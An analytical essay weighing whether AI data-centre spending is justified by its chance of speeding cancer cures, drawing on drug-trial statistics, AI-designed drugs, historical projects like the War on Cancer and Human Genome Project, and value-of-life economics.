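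He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He gives three reasons for believing that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. First, the same few scientists keep making them, which would be odd if they came from luck or long searches. Second, many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Third, many began as cheap side projects. He concludes that powerful AI could multiply the rate by ten, delivering 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

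The argument that some discoveries wait for somebody to have the idea is much better than the slogan about curing cancer, and CRISPR is a good example. Its weakness is that the examples given for it are all successes. People remember a discovery that came late for want of an idea because it looks obvious afterwards. Nobody keeps a list of the good ideas that went nowhere because the measurements didn't exist, so a history of famous discoveries will tend to exaggerate how often a lack of ideas caused the delay.

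His cancer forecast also goes further than his method allows. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and suggests that AI could bring reductions of 95% or more. At 2% a year, 50 years of progress would cut the death rate by 64% and 100 years by 87%. A 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. Some of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory research wouldn't have sped up. Still, even a 64% cut within a decade would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine.

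### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, thinks Amodei has misdiagnosed the problem. She has a stake in the dispute too, because the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that AI excels where it has either complete rules, as in chess, or plenty of representative data, and that biology offers neither. She also argues that medicine has already tried adding intelligence, and that cures have not followed. By some estimates medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, and there are more brilliant scientists than there are places for them to work. Yet the five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, was 20% in the literature she found in 2011 and 21.9% 14 years later.

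Some of Javorsky's evidence is weak. The 73-day figure comes from a projection that Peter Densen, a medical educator, published in 2011. Taken literally, it means that knowledge grows 32-fold every year, which can't be true in any useful sense. Javorsky also describes American drug approvals as flat for decades, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about twice its yearly average in the 2000s. And oesophageal cancer is an unusually discouraging case. Patients with advanced melanoma used to survive for less than a year on average, but in one trial of two immunotherapy drugs, 43% were still alive after ten years.

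Her point about scientists is stronger. She said on a Center for Humane Technology podcast that the world has more scientists than it has laboratory benches and money for experiments. If so, virtual biologists in a data centre would have to wait for the same benches and money. Amodei would presumably answer that the best scientists get far more out of each bench, and that AI would supply more scientists of that quality. So they disagree about how much better a genius is than a good scientist at choosing which experiment to run, and nobody has measured that difference well.

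Javorsky gives examples of medical AI that works, including programs that spot breast cancer in mammograms, predict whether a new compound will be toxic, or help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. She says that start-ups and universities built these from carefully chosen data, and that AI companies then treat such successes as evidence for giant general-purpose models. If she is right, most of the medical benefit could come from systems that need a tiny fraction of the data-centre build-out. In *F Cancer*, Marcus agrees with much, but not all, of her essay.

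A result from November 2026 makes it harder to separate useful specialised tools from wasteful general ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that designed new proteins using only reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the laboratory figures. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets, and 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) did so, with at least one success for each target. In a separate test, the models rewrote the parts of antibodies that bind to their targets, and 66% of the 272 rewritten fragments still bound.

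RFdiffusion, a specialised program from a university laboratory, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, though the comparison is loose because it and GPT-6.2 may have faced targets of different difficulty. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for the 322 designs and choose which ones to test. On a computer benchmark, however, a newer internal OpenAI model scored 43.7%, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. So general models are catching up with specialist ones at a task they weren't built for, which is what Amodei's route requires. But this progress is in molecular design, where good data already existed, and a protein that sticks to its target is still a long way from being a medicine.

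### Where AI-designed drugs stand

In August 2026, Transformer could find no drug on the market that its makers described as discovered by AI. Transformer notes that Moderna's cancer vaccine, which people sometimes cite as an example, was in human trials before ChatGPT existed. Two other drugs have come closer than most to reaching the market as AI discoveries.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. AI identified the protein the drug targets and designed its molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026), the drug's developer, describes a trial in which 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after treatment than before, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. This is promising because existing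 drugs only slow the decline. But each of the four groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. A phase III trial, the large final stage of testing, began in July 2026 with plans for 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, so results can't be available before the middle of 2027.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. The biotech company Nimbus designed it using software that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026) reported the results of a phase III trial that she led. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% of those taking a rival pill. Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, has applied for approval,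 and the decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the FDA had approved neither drug. Neither treats cancer, and neither needed a data centre on the scale that companies are now building. But they do show that computer-designed molecules can work in people, which was reasonable to doubt a few years ago. *AI Meets IPF*, a paper by rentosertib's developers, draws the right lesson about speed, which is that none of AI's advances matter if the drugs don't succeed in trials.

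### Faster discovery or better drugs?

Rentosertib took roughly 18 months to get from the choice of a target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Human trials, which were already the longer stage of drug development, began around the end of 2021 and will have lasted at least five and a half years by the time phase III results are out.

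A simple calculation shows why this limits what AI can do by speeding up discovery. Suppose discovery takes 4 years and human trials and approval take 8, for a total of 12. (The 4 is the top of the range that Insilico Medicine gives for traditional early-stage work. The 8 is close to the seven or eight years that Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives as typical for getting a candidate through the regulatory process.) If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total becomes

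4 ÷ 10 + 8 = 8.4 years.

If discovery takes 4 years and trials take 8, making discovery ten times faster shortens the whole process by 30%. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years of trials. Halving the length of trials would also reduce the total to 8 years, without any help from AI in discovery.

Raising the share of drugs that succeed in trials would help more than discovering them faster. An industry study of drugs in development between 2011 and 2020 found that a drug entering human trials had a 7.9% chance of approval, and a cancer drug had a 5.3% chance. If hospitals can start trials of 20 new cancer drugs a year and 5% succeed, one drug a year will be approved once the first trials finish. The table compares the first 20 years of such a programme if AI speeds up discovery tenfold, doubles the success rate to 10%, or does both.

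| Change | First approvals arrive | Drugs approved within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | after 12 years | 8 |
| Tenfold faster discovery | after 8.4 years | about 12 |
| Doubled success rate | after 12 years | 16 |
| Both | after 8.4 years | about 23 |

Faster discovery gives the programme a head start of 3.6 years, but after that it still produces one drug a year, because the hospitals have no room to test more. A higher success rate increases the number of drugs produced each year for as long as the programme runs. The value of AI to medicine therefore depends heavily on whether it improves the drugs being tested or only adds to the number waiting for tests.

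So far the evidence is mixed. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase I, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. But only 4 of 10 had passed phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, which is about average. The samples are small, but these results would make sense if AI had become good at designing safe molecules without yet being much better than people at working out what causes a disease.

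### The dispute over trials

Amodei thinks trials can get much faster too. In his earlier essay, he argued that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to tell such a small benefit from chance. A drug that works very well needs a smaller trial and can qualify for accelerated approval. He points to the Covid vaccines, which reached the public in nine months. In the 2026 essay, he proposed that regulators prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and dose-finding studies. They might also accept computer-generated comparison groups, which would reduce the number of patients a trial needs.

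Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects that a better drug doesn't take less time to prove effective. Testing whether patients stay free of cancer for five years takes at least five years. Transformer describes her as wanting more and faster early trials in people, while Amodei wants trials to require less.

The statistics of survival trials suggest that each of them is right about different diseases. Such a trial compares the rates at which treated and untreated patients die, and its power depends on the number of deaths it observes. For two groups of equal size, a conventional 5% threshold for a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of deaths it needs is about

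31 ÷ (ln *h*)²,

where *h* is the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate among the untreated. A drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth (*h* = 0.8) needs about 630 deaths. A drug that halves it (*h* = 0.5) needs only about 65. In a cancer that would otherwise kill half of patients within a year, a trial of 200 people would reach 65 deaths in about nine months. So for deadly cancers Amodei is right that a dramatic drug could prove itself quickly.

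For slower diseases, Teslo has the better argument. When few patients die each year, a trial has to run for a long time or enrol thousands of people to record even 65 deaths. The problem would be extreme for a drug meant to prevent cancer in healthy people, because cases would accumulate so slowly. The Covid vaccines avoided it because the virus was spreading so fast that the main Pfizer trial recorded 170 cases within months.

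Both of them want better biomarkers, which are measurements, such as the level of a substance in the blood, that can stand in for survival. If a reliable one existed, a trial could end when the biomarker changed. AI might help find one, but Transformer points out that the data needed to show that a biomarker predicts survival has to come from trials that take as long as they do now.

New treatments must also be approved, and Amodei writes that without reform, AI "will simply jam or overload this system". He is arguing for changing the rules, but his point also implies that a data centre's medical value depends partly on decisions by legislators and regulators, which more computing power cannot replace.

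Patients then have to be able to get the drug. Amodei is fairly relaxed about this because new medicines generally reach people. Hepatitis C is a counterexample. Pills that cure nearly everyone who takes them arrived in the mid-2010s, but the World Health Organization estimated that only about a fifth of people with the infection had been treated by the end of 2022. Javorsky argues in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), that a cancer treatment is flawed if patients risk bankruptcy to get it.

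### How much computing power goes to biomedicine?

No AI company appears to publish the share of its computing power that goes to biomedical work, but a rough estimate is possible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one leading lab's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, mostly developing new models. That leaves at most 27% for customers. Early in 2025 Anthropic found that about 6% of conversations with Claude involved tasks from the life, physical and social sciences. If the same proportion of customers' computing power went to such tasks at the lab Gan describes, all the sciences together would account for less than 2% of the lab's spending on computing power, and biomedicine for only part of that.

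This estimate could be several times too high or too low. Scientific work may use more computing power per conversation than drafting an email does, and the labs run biology projects of their own. More importantly, training a general model supports all its later uses, so some of the 73% will benefit medicine too. But the estimate gives no reason to think that a new gigawatt of data centre capacity would go mainly, or even noticeably, to medicine.

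In October 2025 Eli Lilly announced a supercomputer with a little over 1,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, which it described as the most powerful owned by any drug company. At about two kilowatts each with cooling, the chips would draw roughly two megawatts, or one five-hundredth of a gigawatt. Few organisations have more to gain from a cure for cancer than Lilly, and it could have afforded a much larger machine, so it presumably judged that the money would do more good elsewhere in its research.

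### What one more gigawatt adds

Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer, but he answered "absolutely yes" to whether it will be a critical part of how people cure all disease. Both answers may be right, but neither is an estimate of how much one more gigawatt of data-centre capacity would raise the chance of a breakthrough.

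The amount that more computing power raises the chance of a breakthrough can be far smaller than the chance that AI helps at all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI helps to cure cancer within 20 years if the world keeps the 30 gigawatts it had in August 2026, and that doubling this capacity would raise the chance to 33%. If each doubling adds about the same amount, going from 30 gigawatts to 31 adds roughly 0.14 percentage points, about 1/200 of the original 30%. Altman's ten gigawatts would add about 1.2 points. These inputs are invented, and readers who think a doubling would add ten points, or a tenth of a point, can scale the results accordingly. Whichever figure they use, each further gigawatt adds less than the one before, and the world's capacity is growing quickly.

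Extra computing power might do more by bringing a cure forward. Gan assumes in his model that the pace of AI research rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, a permanent increase from 30 gigawatts to 31 would speed up AI research by about 1.6%. If AI needed another five years of research before it could do what Amodei describes, it would reach that point about a month sooner. Even a month could save many lives, but only if the later steps could also happen a month earlier. If the delay comes from waiting for patient data or trial results, the extra gigawatt would not bring the cure forward.

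Amodei's argument is compatible with all of this. He compares a world with powerful AI to one without it, and his case for building would be strong if the next few gigawatts of data centres determined whether powerful AI arrived at all. Once it has arrived, his reasoning about pilots and planes applies to data centres, because adding more AI helps little when research is already waiting for mice to grow and patients to enrol.

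The added chance also depends on what would otherwise happen to the equipment. Chips and memory are in short supply, so if one company cancels a data centre, another will probably buy most of the equipment. In that case, building the data centre changes who owns the computing power and where it is located, but adds almost nothing to the chance of a cure.

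## How have earlier large bets on science and infrastructure turned out?

Nobody can directly measure how much another gigawatt of data-centre capacity adds to the chance of a cure, but people made similar promises about earlier projects, and those results are known. Reference-class forecasting estimates a project's odds from the record of comparable projects before looking at its details.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps for forecasting a project. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out how widely their results varied, and places the new project within that range. Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum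 expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had already known this but hadn't thought of it when making his own guess. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average and attract 51.4% fewer passengers. If benefits rise and fall with passenger numbers, a line that planners expect to return $1.50 for each dollar of cost will return only about 50 cents. Flyvbjerg blames honest optimism in some cases and, in others, deliberate exaggeration by planners competing for money. In 2004, Britain began adjusting forecasts to correct for both. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the first such adjustment raised the estimated cost of an Edinburgh tram line from £320 million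 to £400 million, and the higher figure still carried a 20% risk of going over budget.

There have been too few very large bets on medicine to calculate averages like these. The War on Cancer and the Human Genome Project are the closest comparisons to AI spending, because their backers also promised cures.

### The War on Cancer

In December 1969 the philanthropist Mary Lasker's campaign ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer" (KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*). President Nixon compared the effort to splitting the atom and landing on the moon, and signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The Act's most optimistic supporters promised a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021).

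The National Cancer Institute's annual budget rose from $227 million in 1971 to $6.01 billion in 2019, for a total of $137.8 billion over those years (Institut national du cancer's *Progress Against Cancer Mortality 50 Years After Passage*). That total is about two-thirds of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, although a dollar bought more in the earlier years.

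Cancer death rates rose for the first two decades of the War on Cancer, which began in 1971. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, found that the age-adjusted rate among American men rose from 249 per 100,000 in 1970 to 280 in 1990. The overall rate has fallen ever since its 1991 peak and was 34% lower by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026). Measuring from the peak overstates the progress since 1971, because smoking had pushed the rate up in the meantime. The fall from 1971 was 27% by 2019 (American Cancer Society's *A Half Century of Progress in 'War on Cancer'* (2021)), which implies about 29% by 2023. The society still expects cancer to kill about 626,000 Americans in 2026.

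The death rate has also fallen more slowly in recent years than Amodei assumes in his forecast for AI. It fell by an average of 1.5% a year in the decade to 2023. At that pace, 50 years of progress would cut it by 53%, compared with 64% at the 2% a year he assumes.

Much of the improvement came from prevention and screening rather than cures. The National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024) describes a modelling study of five common cancers, which estimated that prevention, screening and better treatment averted 5.94 million American deaths between 1975 and 2020.

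| Cancer | Deaths averted | Prevention or screening | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% (less smoking) | 2% |
| Breast | 1 million | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | 0% |

Across all five cancers, reduced smoking accounts for about 57% of the averted deaths, screening for 23% and treatment for 20%. Treatment's share would probably be higher if the study had covered every cancer. These five cause less than half of cancer deaths, and the study left out leukaemia, lymphoma and testicular cancer, which doctors can now often cure with drugs even after they have spread.

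The money may still have been well spent. Treatment averted about 1.2 million deaths from the five cancers. Even if the institute's whole budget had achieved nothing else, it would have spent about $115,000 per death averted. This figure leaves out what drug companies and patients paid, and some of the progress would have happened without the extra funding. But the spending would be good value even if the true cost were several times higher. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Lara and Hershman, 2026) cites a far lower figure of $326 of federal money per year of life gained, though it covers only publicly funded clinical trials.

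Some of the most important results were ones nobody had promised. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* credits the Act with paying for the tools of cell and molecular biology behind later treatments, including immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack tumours. Craig Thompson, then the cancer centre's president, explained that Nixon's comparison with the moon landing had misled people because NASA already knew the physics it needed, while cancer researchers still lacked much of the basic science.

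The pressure for quick results also did some harm. A national breast-screening programme began in 1972, before radiologists and pathologists had enough training to read the results. The oncologist Otis Brawley recounts in The Cancer Letter that a later review of 506 very small growths found that 66 were not cancer, even in its earliest form. Almost all of these women had already been treated, usually with removal of a breast and the chest muscles beneath it.

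### The Human Genome Project

The next major promise came in June 2000, when scientists finished a first draft of the human genome sequence. Clinton (2000), in *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*, predicted that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". He said it was conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know cancer "only as a constellation of stars".

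The Human Genome Project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against an expected $3 billion, and finished two and a half years early, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. Its organisers knew what they had to produce and how to tell when they had produced it. Companies could easily know the same about data centres, and might build them on time and on budget without getting any closer to a cure.

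The medical forecasts did much worse. Francis Collins, who led the project, suggested in 2000 that medicine would see a "complete transformation" in perhaps 15 or 20 years. Joyner and Paneth (2019) checked Collins's predictions and found no effect of the project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. Collins had predicted, for example, that by 2010 a young smoker would quit after learning that his genes raised his risk of lung cancer sixfold. Nobody had found such a gene by 2019, and a review of 18 studies did not support the idea that learning about genetic risks changes behaviour.

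Life expectancy is too crude a test, though, because a treatment can transform a few thousand lives without changing a national average. In Ara's *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026), Ivo Gut, who directs Spain's national genome centre, says sequencing now finds the gene responsible in about half of rare-disease cases. Families used to wait years for a diagnosis, and many never got one. Children with one such disease can't absorb vitamin B12, but once correctly diagnosed they can be given high doses of it, and some recover quickly. Sequencing has also shown that tumours in different organs can share a mechanism, so a breast-cancer drug may work on a kidney tumour.

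Joyner and Paneth were also unlucky to dismiss the new cystic fibrosis drugs as expensive and only modestly effective. Nine months after their article appeared, the FDA approved Trikafta, a combination of three drugs that raised patients' lung function by about 14 percentage points in its main trial. Researchers had found the gene for the disease in 1989, before the genome project began. So Trikafta is good evidence that knowing a gene can lead to an excellent drug, but getting from the gene to the drug took 30 years, and only part of the credit belongs to the genome project.

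The human genome might have been sequenced even without public money, because the private company Celera was racing the public project. Part of what the government paid for was getting the sequence earlier and making it free for everyone to use. Free access mattered a great deal, because researchers built on the public databases in ways nobody had planned. AlphaFold, for instance, uses them to compare a protein with related sequences from many species.

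Estimates of the Human Genome Project's economic return are much less useful than they look. The research organisation Battelle calculated that every federal dollar had produced $141 of economic output by 2010 (Drake, *What is the Human Genome Worth?*), and its 2013 update raised the figure to $178 (The Scientist, 2013). Both figures divide the output of a whole industry by the cost of the original project alone. Counting all $14.5 billion of federal spending on genomics cuts the return to a little over $60 per dollar (The Day, *Human Genome Project paid off in $966 billion life sciences boom*, 2013), which still leaves out private and foreign spending.

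A larger problem is that Battelle counted project workers' salaries as a benefit, when they are a cost. A failed project with a big payroll would also show a return by that method. The economist Robert Topel objected that the right question was what the project had done for people's health (Fierce Biotech's *Report stirs debate over the true impact of the genomics revolution*).

### Railways and fibre-optic cable

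Investors in infrastructure have often been right about a technology and still lost their money. Krugman makes this point about Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s. Railway shares lost most of their value, even though railways went on to transform the economy. At the mania's height, railway investment exceeded 7% of Britain's GDP. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that the lines earned only a quarter of the revenue their builders had expected, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025).

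The next such boom came in the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid more than 80 million miles of fibre-optic cable across the United States, partly because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was actually doubling about once a year, which multiplies traffic by 32 over five years rather than by about 300,000. Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre was still unused (Fortune, 2025). Video streaming and other new uses absorbed much of it in the early 2010s.

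Some of the investors' losses became other people's gains. Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. An owner who pays so little can profit at prices that would have bankrupted the builder, so customers benefit too. But building the networks had still used up labour and materials, and much of the return took about ten years to arrive. At a discount rate of 5%, a benefit that arrives ten years late is worth 39% less.

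AI data centres would survive a ten-year wait for demand much less well than fibre did, because about two-thirds of the money goes on computing equipment that lasts only about five years. Only the building and the grid connection would be left by then, and some of the building's cooling and electrical equipment would be wearing out. The power lines could serve other customers if others wanted electricity in the same place.

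A crash in AI could nonetheless help medical research for a few years. A chip in a working data centre is ready to use, whereas unused fibre carries nothing until someone installs equipment at each end. If AI companies failed, universities and hospitals could rent their chips cheaply until the hardware wore out. The trained models and any scientific discoveries would last longer. So far there is no sign of a glut, and the big technology companies earn far more cash than the fibre builders did, which makes a sudden collapse less likely.

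### Choosing the cases

In all four cases the benefits were real, but many came decades late, and often in a different form or to different people than the backers had promised. This is more a reason to doubt the timetables for AI cures than to doubt that AI will help medicine.

Four famous projects are too few, however, for this to be a statistical result, because Flyvbjerg's method needs enough projects to show how results vary. They are also a skewed sample, since people remember great successes and failures and forget the projects that quietly came to nothing. For example, few people outside computing have heard of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1982 and aimed to build machines that could reason. Japan's government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and it had little commercial effect.

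The answer depends on which cases are chosen. Nixon's two examples, the atomic bomb and the moon landing, were both successes. Ahamed (2026), who has written a book about the crash of 1873, thinks the most significant parallel to AI spending is the American railway boom that preceded the crash. Polio is a more hopeful example from medicine. A charity founded in 1938 to fight the disease paid for the development of a vaccine that succeeded in 1955.

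Advocates of the build-out can reply that none of these cases is a fair comparison because AI can do research itself, whereas a railway can't improve its own design and a genome sequence is useless until somebody interprets it. If cancer research stalled after 1971 because scientists didn't understand the disease, AI that could help them understand it would address that problem. Flyvbjerg concedes that past projects may fail to predict extreme outcomes, and that choosing comparable cases is harder when the technology is new.

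AI's recent successes in research are a good reason to adjust a forecast based on past projects, but not to throw it out. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 grand medical promises comes true on time, which is odds of 1 to 19, and that these successes are five times as likely if AI's promise will come true as if it won't. The odds then become 5 to 19, or a chance of about 21%. That is about four times the starting chance, but failure is still much more likely than success. The chance added by one more gigawatt of data centre capacity would be far smaller.

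How much AI could have shortened earlier delays depends on what caused them. If researchers spent most of the 30 years between the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene and the drug Trikafta working out what to try, AI might have saved most of those years. It could have done much less to shorten patient recruitment or the wait for results. In the five cancers that the National Cancer Institute studied, a fall in smoking accounted for more than half of the averted deaths, and that fall depended on taxes, laws and millions of people deciding to quit.

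## What odds would a cure need to justify the cost?

The spending could be worthwhile even if a cure is unlikely to arrive when its backers promise. Finding the lowest odds that would justify the spending requires an estimate of the cure's value in the same units as the cost.

### How economists value longer life

Economists look at what people will pay, or give up, to lower their own risk of death slightly, rather than trying to price any particular person's life. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, give the example of workers who want an extra $500 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 higher risk of a fatal accident. An employer with 10,000 such workers pays $5 million more a year, and on average one more of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

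Murphy and Topel valued a statistical life at $6.3 million, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time. The figure rises with prices and incomes, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million.

A cure for cancer would mostly add years late in life, so Murphy and Topel also needed a value for a single year at each age. They counted a person's income, the value of free time, and a surplus, which is the amount by which people value what they consume above what they pay for it. For a 50-year-old man earning $60,000, they put income and free time together at $120,000 and the surplus at 2.11 times that. The year is then worth

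$120,000 + 2.11 × $120,000 ≈ $373,000.

The surplus is the least certain part because nobody can observe it directly. Under other assumptions that Murphy and Topel considered, the same year is worth from $169,000 to $731,000. They constrained the total by choosing assumptions that fit the $6.3 million average for people aged 25 to 55. The value of a year peaks around age 50 and falls by more than half by age 80.

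To value a medical advance for one person, they multiplied the value of each future year of life by the increase in the person's chance of living to see it. They discounted the results, added them up, and did the same for every American alive in 2000 and for future generations. They estimated that a permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths was worth nearly $500 billion, a 10% cut $4.7 trillion, and a cure, "if one is feasible", about $50 trillion.

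A 30-year-old American man in 2000 could expect to live 11.3 years longer than one in 1900. Murphy and Topel's figures imply that he should find it hard to choose between those extra years and $1 million in cash. Readers who would keep the years without hesitation should think the estimates are too low.

They used the estimates to argue for medical research. Suppose a new war on cancer costs $100 billion, with a one in five chance of cutting cancer deaths by 1% and a four in five chance of achieving nothing. Its expected benefit is

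0.2 × $500 billion = $100 billion,

so it just about breaks even, despite an 80% chance of total failure. The case for data centres has the same form, with a larger stake and a larger prize.

### Is $50 trillion too high or too low?

The figure is too low in several ways. It is in 2004 dollars, and replacing the $6.3 million with today's $14.2 million would raise it to about $113 trillion. This update is rough because the population has grown and aged since 2000, which would raise the figure, while cancer death rates have fallen, which would lower it. The figure also leaves out the suffering that cancer causes before death and everyone outside the United States. About 15 in 16 cancer deaths happen in other countries. Including them would raise the total a great deal, but by less than the number of deaths suggests, because the method gives less weight to poorer people.

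The main reason to think the figure too high is that Murphy and Topel did not subtract the cost of treatment. They estimated that longer lives since 1970 had been worth $95 trillion to Americans, but that higher medical spending had used up 36% of the gain. For women in the 1990s, the extra spending exceeded the value of the added years at every age except infancy. (Better quality of life, which they didn't count, may have made up the difference.)

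*The price of curing cancer* (Gandjour, 2021) estimates what a cure would cost Germany if it were priced like recent cancer drugs, at about €101,000 per year of life gained. The average German would gain 2.66 years, and total health spending would more than triple. Excluding the price of the drugs, a cure would add only about €10,000 to a person's lifetime health costs, because savings on cancer care would nearly cover the other care needed in the extra years. A high price would therefore be largely a transfer to drug companies, though it could also stop many patients from getting the cure.

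Later research suggests that slowing ageing would be worth even more than curing cancer. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, valued a slowdown in ageing that adds one year to American life expectancy at $38 trillion, and one that adds ten years at $367 trillion. Slower ageing is worth so much because it delays many diseases at once and keeps people healthier, whereas a patient cured of cancer at 75 may soon have a heart attack.

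An earlier draft, *All's Well That Ages Well* (Ellison, Scott and Sinclair, 2021), also valued the eradication of cancer, at $749,400 to a 40-year-old and $361,800 to a newborn. Even the newborn's figure, the lowest of the five ages listed, comes to more than $100 trillion when multiplied by the US population. But these estimates depend heavily on the method. A 2013 study had valued 2.2 extra years of life from slower ageing at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. When Ellison and colleagues adjusted their model to cover similar people with similar assumptions, they still got $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining gap to the 2013 study's assumption that the improvement would arrive gradually, as a real one probably would.

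Other countries would gain too. Scott, Ashwin and colleagues estimate in *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* that one more year of life expectancy would be worth about 4–5% of GDP every year in a range of countries.

A government should put the same value on a life whether it is counting benefits or harms. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency used to count each life saved by air-pollution rules as worth about $11.7 million, but it no longer includes the value of those lives when it assesses the rules. A cost-benefit analysis of a data centre must include both the lives that AI might save and those that the centre's turbines might shorten.

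### The break-even chance

The break-even chance is the added chance of a cure at which the expected benefit equals the cost, so it is simply the cost divided by the benefit. Take a cost of $700 billion, slightly less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026, and Murphy and Topel's original $50 trillion:

$700 billion ÷ $50 trillion = 1.4%.

The spending would pay for itself on the cure alone if it raised the chance of an immediate cancer cure by 1.4 percentage points. A certain and permanent 1.4% cut in cancer deaths would also be enough. The American cancer death rate already falls by about 1.5% a year, so the spending would have to add roughly one extra year of ordinary progress, starting now. That is a low bar, which explains why the argument appeals to people who do the calculation.

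But the calculation assumes that the cure would arrive at once and that, without the spending, it would never arrive at all. Neither is realistic. It makes more sense to treat the spending as bringing forward a cure that researchers would find eventually. Say the cure would otherwise come in 30 years and the spending brings it forward to year 25. At a discount rate of 3%, the gain is

$50 trillion ÷ 1.03²⁵ − $50 trillion ÷ 1.03³⁰ ≈ $3.3 trillion.

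The break-even chance is now $700 billion ÷ $3.3 trillion, or about 21%. It is 15 times as high as before, although the cure and the cost have not changed.

A rough estimate based on deaths gives a similar answer. Cancer kills about 626,000 Americans a year. Murphy and Topel value the remaining life of a 70-year-old at about $2 million, so five years of cancer deaths amount to a loss of about $6.3 trillion, or $2.8 trillion after discounting.

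The 21% figure is still calculated as if medicine had to justify the entire cost. If revenue from other uses covers four-fifths of it, the cure has to justify only the remaining $140 billion, and the break-even chance falls to about 4%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Case | Value of the earlier benefit | Break-even chance if medicine must cover all $700 billion | If it must cover $140 billion |
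|---|---|---|---|
| Cure arrives in year 25 instead of 30 | $3.3 trillion | 21% | 4% |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 3% | $3.2 trillion | 22% | 4% |
| Treatment uses up 36% of the benefit | $2.1 trillion | 34% | 7% |
| Cure worth $113 trillion | $7.4 trillion | 9% | 2% |
| Cure arrives ten years early | $7.1 trillion | 10% | 2% |
| Cure arrives one year early | $0.6 trillion | Cannot break even | 23% |
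| 10% fewer cancer deaths, five years early | $0.3 trillion | Cannot break even | 46% |

The required odds depend most on the share of the cost that other customers pay, followed by the size of the medical advance and the number of years it saves. The discount rate barely affects them, because a higher rate lowers the value of a distant cure but increases the loss from waiting for it, and the two effects nearly cancel.

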